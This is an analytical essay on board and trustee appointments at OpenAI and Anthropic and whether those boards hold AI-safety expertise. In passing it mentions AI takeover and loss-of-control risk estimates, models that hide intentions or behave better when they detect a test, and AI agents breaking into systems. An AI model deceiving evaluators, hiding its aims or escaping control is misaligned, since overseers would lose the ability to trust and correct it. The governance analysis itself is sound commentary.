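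The three empty seats mattered because the vote was close. Dismissing Altman required four of the six votes, which meant everyone except him and Brockman. If two of the empty seats had gone to people who backed Altman, a majority would have been five of eight, and the same four votes would have failed. If one had gone to a director who shared the four's doubts, they could have lost a vote and still dismissed him.

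Altman had also tried to remove Toner from the board. In October 2023 she and two colleagues at Georgetown University published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. Toner said on a podcast in May 2024 that Altman then lied to other directors to push her out. A person familiar with Altman's view had told The New Yorker that he was clumsy in trying to remove her but did not try to manipulate anyone. If a supporter of Altman's had taken her seat, the vote against him would have failed.

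Some of the best evidence comes from Sutskever's October 2025 deposition in Musk's lawsuit. He testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". His testimony makes it likely that the departures of early 2023 helped bring about the dismissal, and that both sides understood what a new director could change. It does not establish that Altman blocked anyone for caring about safety.

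Nearly every account of the dispute comes from a participant or from a journalist relying on participants. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz has long treated it as a fight for control of the board. His *OpenAI #16* reviewed a later profile of Altman that covered the same events. He thought the profile was mostly fair, but that it sometimes framed things to make them look suspicious.

### A board without safety specialists

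During the crisis, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter demanding that the board resign. They suggested Bret Taylor and Will Hurd as new lead independent directors. Taylor joined the board as chair, alongside Larry Summers, a former treasury secretary, and D'Angelo kept his seat.

Confino (2023) wrote in *Larry Summers, who more and more thinks ‘ChatGPT is coming for the cognitive class’* that Altman had secured a more favourable board. The departing directors gained something too, because neither Altman nor Brockman got his seat back at that point and Altman accepted an outside investigation. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, took a non-voting observer's seat, which it gave up in July 2024 while competition regulators were examining the partnership.

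Much of the early criticism concerned Summers himself and the board's lack of diversity rather than AI safety. Jeff Hauser, who runs the watchdog group Revolving Door Project, treated the choice of Summers as proof that OpenAI was not serious about humanity's interests. In *Larry Summers Ascent to OpenAI Board Is Awful News for Humanity*, he criticized Summers's support for cryptocurrency, warnings about inflation and self-promotion. In December, two members of Congress, Barbara Lee and Emanuel Cleaver, urged OpenAI to make its board more diverse. Its only women, Toner and McCauley, had left, and all three remaining directors were white men.

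In March 2024 OpenAI appointed its next three directors, all women: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo, then chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart. OpenAI emphasised their experience of leading global organisations and dealing with complicated regulation. Altman regained his seat the same day, after the law firm WilmerHale finished the outside investigation and concluded that his conduct did not require his removal.

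*OpenAI* (Zvi, 2024), written four days later, called the three women "mysteries with respect to AI". As far as Mowshowitz could tell, none of them had technical knowledge of the field or had ever expressed an opinion about its dangers. He thought Altman was firmly back in control, but saw some grounds for hope. The new directors had no known strong ties to Altman, so they might not take his side in another crisis. He also pointed out that people tend to worry about AI wiping out humanity once somebody raises the subject, and that directors new to the field might do the same. But he wrote that they might equally have been picked because they didn't care.

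Two years later it is still hard to say which guess was right. These directors have not publicly opposed Altman, but there has also been no further attempt to remove him. In 2025 OpenAI hired Simo to run its applications business under Altman, and she was no longer a director when the company completed its restructuring that October.

Toner and McCauley were more worried about Altman's seat than about the newcomers. In The Economist in May 2024, they listed his return to the board and the departure of senior safety staff among developments that "bode ill" for OpenAI's attempt to govern itself. Taylor and Summers rejected their account in the same magazine a few days later, saying that WilmerHale had found no safety concern that required replacing Altman. Taylor and Summers had overseen the WilmerHale review, and OpenAI published only a summary, so outsiders could not verify much of what they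 said.

### A general and a professor

Paul Nakasone's appointment in June 2024 drew a much louder reaction, mostly from people worried about surveillance. OpenAI said his experience would help it protect its systems and understand how AI could strengthen cybersecurity.

Edward Snowden, who exposed mass surveillance by the National Security Agency (NSA) in 2013, responded to OpenAI's appointment of a former NSA head by telling people never to trust the company or its products again. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, said the appointment had some logic to it, because he expected mass surveillance to be AI's biggest application. Mark Warner, the Democrat who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed the appointment.

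Earlier in June, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher OpenAI had dismissed that spring, had published a long essay arguing that AI developers could not keep their secrets from foreign governments. Someone who mainly feared the theft of powerful models could see Nakasone's career as an excellent qualification, because few people know more about how governments steal secrets than a former NSA director. But this expertise does not help much with a model that hides its intentions from the company that built it.

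Zico Kolter joined the board in August 2024, when OpenAI's reputation on safety was suffering. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led the company's alignment work, had both left in May, and Leike had complained publicly that OpenAI was putting products ahead of safety. OpenAI said Kolter brought "expertise in AI safety and alignment" and called him an invaluable technical director. It also put him on the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which he has chaired since September 2024.

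Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, told O'Brien in November 2025 that Kolter's background made sense for the role and that Kolter seemed a good choice to lead the committee. He said this even though OpenAI had subpoenaed him in connection with its legal fight with Musk. He was less sure about the committee itself, and thought its commitments could turn out to be very important or just words on paper.

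### Investors and bankers

OpenAI appointed Adebayo Ogunlesi in January 2025, a week before it announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres. His decades of experience financing airports and power plants were useful for that plan. People who wanted closer oversight of safety had less reason to welcome the appointment, and their discussion of directors like him was mostly about conflicts of interest.

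Summers left the board in November 2025 for reasons unrelated to AI. A congressional committee had released emails showing that he stayed in friendly contact with Jeffrey Epstein for years after Epstein's 2008 conviction for a sex offence. OpenAI thanked him for his contributions and said it respected his decision.

His departure opened a seat in the same month that Not for Private Gain asked for a new, independent Foundation director with relevant expertise. OpenAI added no one for eight months, then appointed two bank chiefs, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards on 21 July 2026. Taylor praised them for using technology "to reshape financial services and expand opportunity at global scale". Dina saw the appointments as the clearest sign yet in OpenAI's governance that it was preparing to go public, which Bloomberg reported could happen as early as 2027.

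Neither man was what the campaigners had asked for, because both joined the board of the business as well as the Foundation's and neither had a background in AI safety. Vince might still be useful, because he has seen from a chief executive's side what a bank's risk committee can and cannot find out. But OpenAI did not present either appointment as a safety measure, and both came in the same summer as the attack on Hugging Face.

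### Why Christiano joined

On 9 September 2026, seven weeks after appointing the bankers, OpenAI announced a new director who thought AI companies might soon lose control of their products. A day earlier, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned in protest at what he considered irresponsible AI development. Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026) described the appointment as coming amid renewed scrutiny of OpenAI's safety procedures.

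Taylor said Christiano's government experience and technical judgement would strengthen the board's oversight. The OpenAI Foundation described him as "an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate" and said its governance was stronger with people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions.

Christiano's own statement was blunter. He did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level. He was joining because he believed OpenAI could significantly reduce that risk if it "rises to the occasion". He added that this was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of its safety practices in particular.

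Christiano's argument for urgency starts with AI systems that can do AI research. OpenAI had predicted that it might be able to fully automate this research within 18 months. He thought it could take from several months to several years. Once it happens, each improvement in training would produce more and better automated researchers, which could then find further improvements. He thought the evidence was very uncertain but suggested that this loop might be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and shortages of computing power. In that case, the following six months could bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was invented.

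He expected this to produce AI far more capable than people while developers still trained their systems to maximize reward. If they built such systems without better alignment methods, he expected people to lose control permanently, and wrote that "most people could die". He gave his estimates of 4 percent over one year and 15 percent over three as rough statements of belief, not the output of a model.

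Christiano also wrote that reducing the risk to an acceptable level would require coordination within and between countries, which no company's board can arrange. But a developer acting alone could slow down when necessary, publish evidence about its risks and work towards shared safety standards. Outsiders can judge him by whether OpenAI does these things over the next year or two. If it did none of them, then by his own account his appointment would not have achieved much.

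### What he can and cannot do

He is a director only of the Foundation and a non-voting observer at OpenAI Group PBC, but Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* wrongly reported that he was joining the boards of both OpenAI and its nonprofit.

This restriction has a benefit, because a Group vote would have disqualified Christiano from being the second Foundation-only director whom the attorneys general had required. Choosing him arguably went beyond what OpenAI had promised, since the published terms did not require this director to know anything about AI safety and the company could have appointed another banker.

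Christiano also kept his government job as a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced AI models for the US government. He has agreed to recuse himself there from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Without the second recusal, he could have studied competitors' unreleased models while sitting on OpenAI's board.

The recusal is sensible, but it means the government can no longer use one of its most experienced evaluators for evaluations. It also may not cover the standards that CAISI helps to develop for the whole industry, which affect OpenAI as much as its rivals. OpenAI did not explain whether advice on a general standard would count as an OpenAI-related matter.

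### Can a safety researcher join OpenAI and stay independent?

Christiano's statement started a long argument among people who work on AI safety. The harshest critic was a researcher who, like Christiano, had once been affiliated with OpenAI. This critic wrote that such ties had led safety researchers, including the two of them, to behave with less integrity. The critic also resigned from Constellation, a centre in Berkeley where many safety researchers work, because Christiano's ideas had so much influence on its strategy.

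The critic saw Christiano's appointment as part of a wider problem, in which AI companies have captured much of the safety community over the past decade by giving its members jobs, access and a hope of influence. The critic argued that people who want to keep those things avoid saying plainly what the companies are doing, and that Christiano had in effect committed himself to the same silence by joining the board. The critic expected other researchers to follow his example.

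One participant defended a division of labour in which some thoughtful people join powerful institutions and argue for caution inside them, though they speak less freely in public, while others stay outside and say what they like. Another replied that it was crazy for the world to force people to choose between these roles, and crazier that everyone took this for granted. The division of labour also works only if enough respected people remain outside, and another participant had trouble naming anyone who shared Christiano's views, wrote as much as Christiano used to and was still independent.

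The most specific charge concerned an agreement Christiano signed when he left OpenAI's staff in 2021. The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in May 2024 that departing employees had promised never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI apologised and said it would not enforce these terms. Christiano had never said publicly whether he had signed, even while he worked on AI safety for the government. When asked in September 2026, he confirmed that he had signed the standard agreement, but he disagreed with his questioners about its legal and practical effect. He said he owned no OpenAI shares when he joined the government and owns none now.

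At least one commenter changed their mind twice during the exchange. They thought technical work for OpenAI was unethical but called a board seat defensible, and they trusted Christiano to resign and explain why if he concluded that it was doing harm. They began to doubt him after the news about the agreement, which he had kept quiet about for years, but his explanation seemed reasonable enough to restore most of their trust.

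Other people cared less about his character than about whether the job gave him any power. Some had not known that the SSC could hold back a release, and one said that this, if true, would be a strong reason to think better of OpenAI's governance. But that person doubted it would prevent the worst outcomes, because they thought most of the danger comes from training a model and using it inside the company. Others suspected that OpenAI could ignore its own rules. People also asked Christiano whether the Foundation could hire its own safety researchers.

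Readers also disagreed about the tone of Christiano's statement. He had posted notes on how he would communicate as a director, and readers took these to mean that the statement was milder than it would otherwise have been. One mocked him for softening his language just when newspapers were reporting on AI agents breaking into other companies' systems. Another thought the statement was unusually stark for him, because his alarm had grown more than his new position had softened his language.

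The word "doomer" in the headlines amused people who knew Christiano's earlier work. For years many of them had seen him as the field's leading optimist, in contrast to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that alignment was far harder. VentureBeat reported in March 2024 that some staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, opposed hiring him because they thought his links to the effective altruism movement would make the agency less objective.

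The general objection is plausible, because a researcher who depends on a company for money or access has a reason to be polite about it. Money matters less in Christiano's case, since he has no shares to lose, but access matters more. If he criticised OpenAI openly, managers and other directors might tell him less. He also owes the company confidentiality as a director. The critics were probably right that the public would hear less from him about OpenAI in particular. Whether his appointment is worth that loss depends on how he votes, which the public can't see.

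### What he has said since

Two months later, Christiano had become more vocal about the risk. He gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto over three evenings in November 2026, and in the first he called an AI takeover a high risk within three years. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview published on 16 November, he spoke as a private citizen, not for the board, and put the chance of a takeover over the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk".

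The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, presented this remark as an estimate of about 10 percent, two and a half times his September figure of 4 percent. He said only that the risk was closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. If the comparison is by ratio, that is already true of 4 percent, because 10 is two and a half times 4, while 4 is four times 1. He could therefore have said the same thing in September without contradicting himself. He had probably become more worried, though, because he pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month.

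He also said the risk would be significantly above 10 percent if developers went ahead at full speed. In that case, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three. According to Patel, he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping such a system under control. Multiplying one third by one half gives about 17 percent, which is roughly consistent with his estimate of significantly above 10 percent.

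His main proposal was that AI developers should stop improving their training algorithms for now. He reasoned that a company might one day want to slow down because its models were becoming dangerous, but feel unable to if a rival government had already stolen its methods and would pull ahead. Developers therefore needed to secure their secrets before discovering more. He said "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of their work on algorithms. He estimated that fixing the problem would take months, possibly six to twelve.

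Christiano admitted that few people share this view. According to Constantin, he thought a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to one, but he did not say who supported one, so it is unclear whether any of his fellow directors did.

He also told Patel that AI developers' governance was probably "not mature enough to notice when things are starting to go off the rails". By then he had been one of the people responsible for governance at OpenAI for two months. He may have been speaking about the industry in general, but he did not exclude his own committee.

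In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) warmly praised the interview. He wrote that Christiano's remarks were more important than his own commentary and, apart from the timing, were close to what Christiano might have said in 2016. He was endorsing Christiano's message, not necessarily his board seat. Still, the prediction that Christiano would fall silent looks mistaken so far. A narrower version has held up better, because he has criticised the leading developers as a group but has said very little about particular decisions at OpenAI.

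### Who is speaking for the safety field?

Safety advocates have judged these directors mostly by what they knew about AI and whether they would stand up to Altman. Experience running a bank or a media company has impressed them little. Even those who welcomed an appointment tended to say it would matter only if the SSC had real power and good information, as Calvin did about Kolter and several people did about Christiano.

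People disagree over whether someone who understands the dangers of AI should accept a seat. Some think OpenAI will build dangerous systems either way, so it is better to have such a person on the board. Others think a respected name makes the company look safer than it is and attracts talented people to it. Both could be true of the same appointment. The disagreement is partly factual, because it depends on how much power the expert would have. Being able to delay a model may justify some lost candour, but just attending meetings does not.

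These opinions come from a small, vocal group of bloggers, campaigners, former insiders and forum commenters. Most people who work on AI safety have published nothing about any of these directors. Many work for AI companies or would like to, and others work for governments and have to be careful about what they say. Christiano has worked with many of them, which may have made some kinder to him in public and others reluctant to comment. People satisfied with an appointment also have less reason to write about it than people angry about it.

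OpenAI's staff are the largest group to have named the directors they wanted. In November 2023, they asked for Taylor and Hurd, neither of whom was an AI safety researcher.

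## How were Anthropic's appointments received?

Paul Christiano, who later joined OpenAI's board, was one of the first five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and left in April 2024. The Trust appears to have chosen eight people since then, four trustees and four directors, none of whom has done alignment research. Safety advocates have complained about this pattern much more than about any single appointment.

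A lack of safety expertise matters less among trustees than among directors. Trustees don't need to understand a safety test if they can recognise a director who does. Directors must judge the evidence themselves or rely on managers to explain it. A Trust of generalists could work quite well if it elected safety specialists to the board, but Anthropic's Trust has mostly elected other generalists.

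### The first five trustees

Anthropic said when it announced the Trust in September 2023 that the trustees had expertise in fields including AI safety and national security. Christiano, who then ran the Alignment Research Center, was the AI safety specialist. Jason Matheny headed the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advises the US government, and had worked on technology and national security at the White House. Neil Buddy Shah and Kanika Bahl ran global health charities. Zach Robinson ran the American arm of Effective Ventures, a charity that housed projects of the effective altruism movement, which has long funded work on AI safety.

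*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by outside lawyers who helped to design the Trust, called its members experts in AI and ethics. This was generous even then, because three of the five had worked mainly in charities or consulting.

Matheny left in December 2023, according to Anthropic to avoid conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work. Christiano left four months later to head AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, the government body now called CAISI. Neither explanation suggests a quarrel, but Anthropic did little to publicise the departures. In May 2026, Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information still included Matheny as a trustee in a list of Anthropic's leaders.

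Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked AI companies' safety practices on his website AI Lab Watch, thought it "maybe quite concerning" if the Trust had lost its two AI safety experts without replacing them and was electing directors from other fields. He was also disappointed that Anthropic had not made sure he knew. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, later quoted his reaction on the same forum. On the narrow definition of safety expertise, the Trust had lost one expert, Christiano, and had no others.

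| Date | Joined the Trust | Left the Trust | Trustees afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Neil Buddy Shah, Kanika Bahl, Paul Christiano, Jason Matheny, Zach Robinson | – | 5 |
| December 2023 | – | Jason Matheny | 4 |
| April 2024 | – | Paul Christiano | 3 |
| June 2025 | Richard Fontaine | – | 4 |
| January to July 2026 | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar (January), Ben Bernanke (July) | Kanika Bahl, Zach Robinson (both by July) | 4 |
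| August 2026 | – | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | 3 |
| October 2026 | Christopher Stubbs | – | 4 |

The Trust had only three members for about fourteen months after Christiano left. Shah, who chairs it, is the only founding trustee who remains.

### A security expert, a judge, an economist and an astrophysicist

In June 2025 the trustees appointed Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Anthropic cited his years in government and the growing effect of advanced AI on national security. A day earlier the company had announced models built for American national security agencies, so his knowledge was useful to its business as well as its mission. People who mainly fear that a hostile government will steal or misuse powerful AI could reasonably call this a safety appointment, but it did much less for those who worry about losing control of the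 AI itself.

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar became a trustee in January 2026. He had been a justice of the California Supreme Court and led the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Anthropic praised his background in law, governance and international affairs. In 2025 he had also helped lead an expert group that advised California's governor on regulating the most advanced AI models. He probably knew more about AI policy than any other trustee appointed after 2023.

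He stayed for just over six months. According to Constantin's *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy* (2026), he became Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer in August, managing its relations with the US government and reporting to Daniela Amodei. Anthropic's relations with the Trump administration were very strained, and he was well qualified to help. But trustees are supposed to choose directors who can dismiss the company's managers, and he now works for one of them.

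There is no public evidence that the prospect of a job influenced anything Cuéllar did as a trustee. It would still be useful to know when he and Anthropic began discussing the job, because he was a trustee when the Trust elected a director in April and appointed a colleague in July. The other trustees have now seen that the role can lead to a senior job at the company. A waiting period, like the one for commissioners in Senator Sanders's bill, would reduce this problem.

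Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014, is the best-known trustee. According to Anthropic, Daniela Amodei said his judgement would help the company anticipate how AI affects workers and economies, and Shah praised his handling of the 2008 financial crisis. He had underestimated the danger beforehand, telling Congress in March 2007 that the trouble in risky mortgages seemed likely to be contained.

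The Next Web's *Anthropic puts the man who steered the Fed through 2008* (2026) summarised the arguments about his appointment without naming the people who made them. Sceptics doubted that a structure like the Trust could withstand commercial pressure, given what had happened at OpenAI. Supporters replied that trustees with no money at stake were better than no check at all, and that a famous trustee makes it more embarrassing for a company to ignore the Trust's advice. That is probably true, but only if the public learns that the company ignored him.

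Bernanke has taken some interest in the risk of extinction. Kingston noted that Bernanke had endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Endorsing a book doesn't show that he can evaluate a model, but he seems unlikely to dismiss the subject as science fiction.

Christopher Stubbs joined in October 2026. He was on one of the teams that discovered the universe's expansion is accelerating, and he advises the US government as a member of JASON, an independent group of scientists. Kahn reported that Daniela Amodei praised his record of following evidence "even when it went against the prevailing wisdom of the field". Stubbs has written about how to reproduce scientific results when AI models give different answers to the same question.

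He is probably the trustee best prepared to read a technical report critically. Experimental physicists often ask whether a result is real or comes from a faulty instrument, and the same question is useful for safety tests. He would still have to learn which faults to look for in a language model, such as behaving better when it detects a test.

### The Trust's first two directors

In May 2024, Jay Kreps, chief executive of the data company Confluent, became the first director elected by the Trust. Anthropic emphasised his experience of building technology companies and said his knowledge of data infrastructure would help it develop products for business customers. These are ordinary reasons for choosing a director and would have made just as much sense if investors had picked him.

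Luke Muehlhauser left the board at the same time to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy, where he ran grantmaking on AI governance and policy. He was the only outside director who had made a career of reducing AI risks. The board therefore lost safety expertise just as the Trust held its first election, although he was not a Trust director and the trustees had no say in his departure.

Kreps's appointment came two days after Stein-Perlman published a post asking whether the Trust might be powerless. Forum commenters were glad that the Trust had elected somebody. One was about 75 percent confident that Anthropic had timed the announcement partly to head off bad publicity, but accepted that the appointment itself had probably been in preparation for some time.

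Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, joined the board in May 2025. Shah cited his leadership, his philanthropy and his commitment to dealing with AI's effects on society. Hastings had recently given Bowdoin College $50 million for a programme on AI and humanity, so he had at least shown an interest in the subject before his appointment.

In a forum discussion later that year, one critic wrote that neither appointment was reassuring, because Kreps and Hastings lacked relevant expertise and were not working on Anthropic full time, and because the Trust had elected them long after it first could. A defender replied that all five board seats were by then full, and that taking a few months to find the right person was fine. The defender also complained that people who discuss AI safety online rarely understand how boards normally work or why they work that way.

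The critic replied that a normal board would be far from enough for a company trying to build AI that could transform the world. Most of the disagreement is about this point. Hastings is an excellent outside director by the standards of a large technology company, since he has run a public company for decades and sat on the boards of Microsoft and Facebook. But the critic wanted someone who would treat overseeing Anthropic as their main job and could argue with its researchers about their results.

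### The directors of 2026

Chris Liddell joined Anthropic's board on 13 February 2026. He had been finance chief of Microsoft, General Motors and International Paper, and deputy White House chief of staff in Trump's first term. In the company's announcement, Daniela Amodei said his kind of judgement and experience was "exactly what we seek on our board". Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft, GM Executive Liddell to Board* (2026) highlighted his role in taking General Motors public. Anthropic filed confidentially for its own share sale less than four months later, so his experience was clearly useful for reasons other than safety.

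Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, followed on 14 April. He trained as a physician and ran the company's drug development before taking over in 2018. He comes closest of the outside directors to meeting the broad definition of safety expertise, because drug companies have to persuade a regulator that a product is safe before selling it, and he has spent much of his career producing and defending the evidence for that.

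In 2019, during his time at Novartis, the Food and Drug Administration criticised the company's subsidiary AveXis over its gene therapy Zolgensma. AveXis had known before the drug's approval that some data from tests on mice had been manipulated, but told the regulator only afterwards. Novartis said it had wanted to finish its own investigation first. The regulator kept the drug on the market and did not think the problem changed the evidence from human trials. An AI company that gets a worrying test result before a release faces much the same choice about when to disclose it.

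Kreps resigned on 22 May, and loops presumed that he had a conflict of interest. The conflict may have been that IBM, which develops its own AI models, had agreed the previous December to buy Confluent.

KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story on Anthropic's S-1, reported that the company has a safety and risk committee whose members are Narasimhan and Liddell. Hastings is the lead independent director, who usually speaks for the outside directors when the chair is an executive.

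Dario Amodei is not on the committee, so Anthropic has met one version of the demand for CEO exclusion. But neither of the committee's two members, Narasimhan and Liddell, has a background in AI research, whereas OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has at least Christiano and Zico Kolter. Narasimhan and Liddell will probably ask sensible questions about general risk management, but will find it much harder to judge a test of a model's honesty. They must also both agree to reach a majority.

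### When did the Trust's directors become a majority?

Anthropic promised in 2023 that the Trust would elect a majority of the board by September 2027. When Narasimhan joined in April 2026, the company announced that directors appointed by the Trust now made up a majority. The board had seven members, so the Trust must have elected at least four. Anthropic had credited the Trust with electing Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan, but it was not obvious who the fourth was.

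Kingston first assumed it was Liddell. He found this odd because the announcement of Liddell's appointment, unlike those for Kreps and Hastings, did not mention that the Trust had elected him. After an exchange with Stein-Perlman, he decided Anthropic was more likely counting Daniela Amodei.

In 2025 all five board seats were full, and at least one participant in the forum discussion understood that the Trust could already fill a third seat. If that was right, one of Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, the investor director, must have been sitting in a seat that belonged to the Trust. The trustees could have left Daniela Amodei in that seat and counted her as their choice.

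In October 2026, loops concluded by elimination that the fourth director was Liddell, after putting both Amodeis in the common shareholders' seats and Razavi in the preferred seat. That seating assumes the answer to the disputed question, because if Daniela Amodei had one of the Trust's seats, Liddell could have had the second common seat and the totals would be the same.

In the S-1's opening description of the board, Anthropic wrote that the directors elected by the Trust would be a majority of the "authorized members". This counts seats, including empty ones, and names nobody, so it does not settle the matter. Liddell still seems somewhat more likely to have been elected by the Trust, because the Trust gained its right to four seats in the month he joined, but this is an inference.

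The company's announcement was accurate on either reading. The Trust had four of the seven directors for 38 days, from 14 April until Kreps left on 22 May, and three of six afterwards. The identity of the fourth director affects how many of the Trust's remaining directors are outsiders. If it was Liddell, the Trust still has three outside directors. If it was Daniela Amodei, the company's president, the Trust has two, Hastings and Narasimhan, and she holds one of the seats meant to provide a check on the company's managers.

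Anthropic could end this argument with a one-sentence statement. It did not help that, as Kingston pointed out, after Anthropic announced that the Trust had achieved its majority, it kept describing that majority as still to come on a page about the Trust.

### A good governance body

Two days after Anthropic filed its S-1, Mowshowitz wrote that the Trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Stubbs's arrival a week earlier had evidently not changed Mowshowitz's view. The remark is partly a compliment. He did not accuse the trustees of being weak or dishonest, and he expected the Trust to run Anthropic once enough of the founders had left.

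Kingston thought the trustees might represent some parts of AI safety well, particularly foreign policy and economic disruption, but saw much less expertise in alignment and loss of control. He wrote this before Stubbs joined, when the only trustees were Shah, Fontaine and Bernanke.

Anthropic's descriptions of the Trust support this criticism. In July 2026, Anthropic listed the trustees' experience as global health, national security, law, policy and economics, but not AI safety. In its S-1 three months later, it told investors that it intended the trustees to have expertise in "AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise". The only trustee to join between the two documents was an astrophysicist. The S-1 statement is defensible because it describes an intention, but a reader would reasonably expect at least one trustee to be an AI safety expert.

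The case for the Trust's choices is that Anthropic already has plenty of technical knowledge and needs outsiders for other things, such as judgement in a crisis, experience with regulators, and enough standing to make people listen. Dario Amodei helped to write an early survey of AI safety problems, his co-founder Chris Olah is a pioneer of research into what happens inside neural networks, and the company employs many alignment researchers. Almost all the reasons that Daniela Amodei and Shah gave for the appointments of Liddell, Bernanke and Stubbs concern non-technical strengths like these.

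OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 gives this argument some support. The directors who dismissed Sam Altman cared about safety and had the votes, but could not persuade the staff or investors that they were right. Investors would find it harder to dismiss Hastings, Narasimhan and a former chair of the Federal Reserve as naive if they said publicly that a chief executive had to go. A little-known alignment researcher might understand the danger better but still fail to persuade investors.

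But this assumes that Hastings or Narasimhan would notice the problem. The founders' knowledge can help them run the company safely, but outside directors cannot use it to check the founders. If Dario Amodei is wrongly confident that a new model is safe, the board needs somebody who can see the mistake without his help.

Adding safety researchers would not necessarily solve this either. One participant in the 2025 forum discussion suspected that any researcher the Trust elected would probably already be in Dario Amodei's professional network and would agree with Anthropic's general approach to managing risk. The Trust has not said publicly whether it looked for an alignment specialist without such ties.

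How much this matters depends partly on how hard the alignment problem is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, wrote that Anthropic looks great to people who think the problems are difficult but solvable with its methods. If the main need is operational excellence and people who care about the future, its shortcomings seem fixable. He thought the outlook was rather grim for everyone if the problems are well beyond what those methods can solve.

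A board of experienced executives could make sure that a company follows good safety procedures, pays attention to warnings and does not cut corners before a deadline. If good procedures are enough, Narasimhan may be a better director than most alignment researchers would be. But if Anthropic's methods are fundamentally inadequate, the board needs someone who can recognise this and say so, and a record of excellent management elsewhere doesn't help much with that.

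Some critics have been gentler on Anthropic than on OpenAI, even though OpenAI now has more safety expertise among its directors. The critic who found Kreps and Hastings unconvincing still considered Anthropic the best governed of the companies trying to build AI as capable as people, though they said this was not a very high bar. They based that judgment on a good opinion of Dario Amodei and other executives, formed partly from private knowledge, rather than on the Trust. Readers who don't know the executives can't share that confidence, and the Trust is supposed to protect against it being misplaced.

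### How much influence do the trustees have?

Apart from electing and removing directors, the trustees mainly give advice. The defender in the forum discussion wrote that Anthropic consulted them before changing its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities. They also received reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before the company released it. If this is still the practice, the trustees should know about a dangerous model early enough to object. Anthropic does not need their approval to release a model, so an objection would work only if managers accepted it or the directors acted on it.

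The most concrete public claim about the trustees' influence concerns Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic limited to selected organisations in April 2026 because the model was so good at hacking. The trustees reportedly advised the company on that decision. If true, this is encouraging, because it means managers involved the Trust in an important decision that cost the company sales. But it is weak evidence that the Trust changed anything, since Anthropic had strong reasons of its own to be careful and might have made the same decision without asking.

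Outsiders disagree widely about how strong the Trust is. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, told investors that the Trust had enormous influence and could block important decisions under terms the company had not disclosed. Safety advocates have mostly worried that the Trust has too little influence. Both groups were judging an agreement they could not read, and loops urged Anthropic and the Trust to publish it.

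Anthropic has sometimes had reason to play down the Trust's power. After the crisis at OpenAI, investors wanted to know whether a small group could cause a similar one at Anthropic. Time reported in 2024 that the company's general counsel had repeatedly assured them that it could not. The forum critic thought the Trust had strong powers on paper, but that reassuring investors weakened it. If employees and investors believe the trustees will never confront management, they will be more surprised, and probably more hostile, if the trustees ever do.

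Managers also have some influence over the Trust. Anthropic says the trustees select new trustees "in consultation with the company", and they must notify the board's nominating committee before an appointment. KSL reported that Anthropic is using an exemption for controlled companies to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. As far as outsiders know, she cannot veto a new trustee, but the trustees would have to want a candidate quite badly to appoint someone she strongly opposed.

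The critic proposed several changes that would not require new trustees. An alignment researcher could report directly to the Trust, ideally as its employee, with no Anthropic shares and no fear of being fired by the company. The Trust could hire other full-time staff, and one or more trustees could make it their main job and spend time talking to employees and outside experts. Dario Amodei could also tell employees that he would not fight the board or the Trust if they tried to remove him, and that employees should not fight on his behalf. This last change would be easy to make and possibly the most valuable, given how OpenAI's employees reacted in 2023.

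Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggested that investors should test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Safety advocates have the same question. Anthropic's revenue has grown extremely fast for most of the Trust's existence, so the company's directors have rarely had to choose between acting on a safety concern and meeting a revenue target.

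The Trust could answer much of the criticism simply by electing a safety specialist to the seat that Kreps left. One forum participant with experience of corporate boards had warned against reading too much into an empty seat. A board may have emergency candidates but prefer to wait while its first choice sells shares in a competitor or completes a compulsory break after a government job. That could explain a delay of several months. By early December 2026 the seat had been empty for more than six months, during which Anthropic prepared its share sale and went public.

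## How can a board demand be worded so that it is not met in name only?

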